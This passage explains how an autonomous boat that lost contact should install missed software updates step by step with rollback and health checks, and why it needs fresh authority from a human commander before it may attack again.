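If the boat is fit to continue, it installs the updates it missed. It can skip old recognition models, because each new model completely replaces the previous one. It can't safely skip an update that converts stored data, such as maps, from one format to the next. If the boat is on version 5, engineers have probably tested the step from version 8 to version 9 many times but may never have tested going straight from 5 to 9, so the boat should take those steps in order and run its health checks after each. If each of the four steps has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 8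 per cent, so the boat needs to keep a working version throughout the process in case it has to go back.

A boat that passes every check still has no permission to attack, because its old authority expired months ago and installing the update shouldn't renew it. To check for fouled sensors, headquarters could first have the boat patrol for a few days beside boats that never lost contact and compare their reports. If the reports agree, a commander who knows the current situation can issue new authority for the model version now on board, with a new expiry time, area and limit on the number of attacks.
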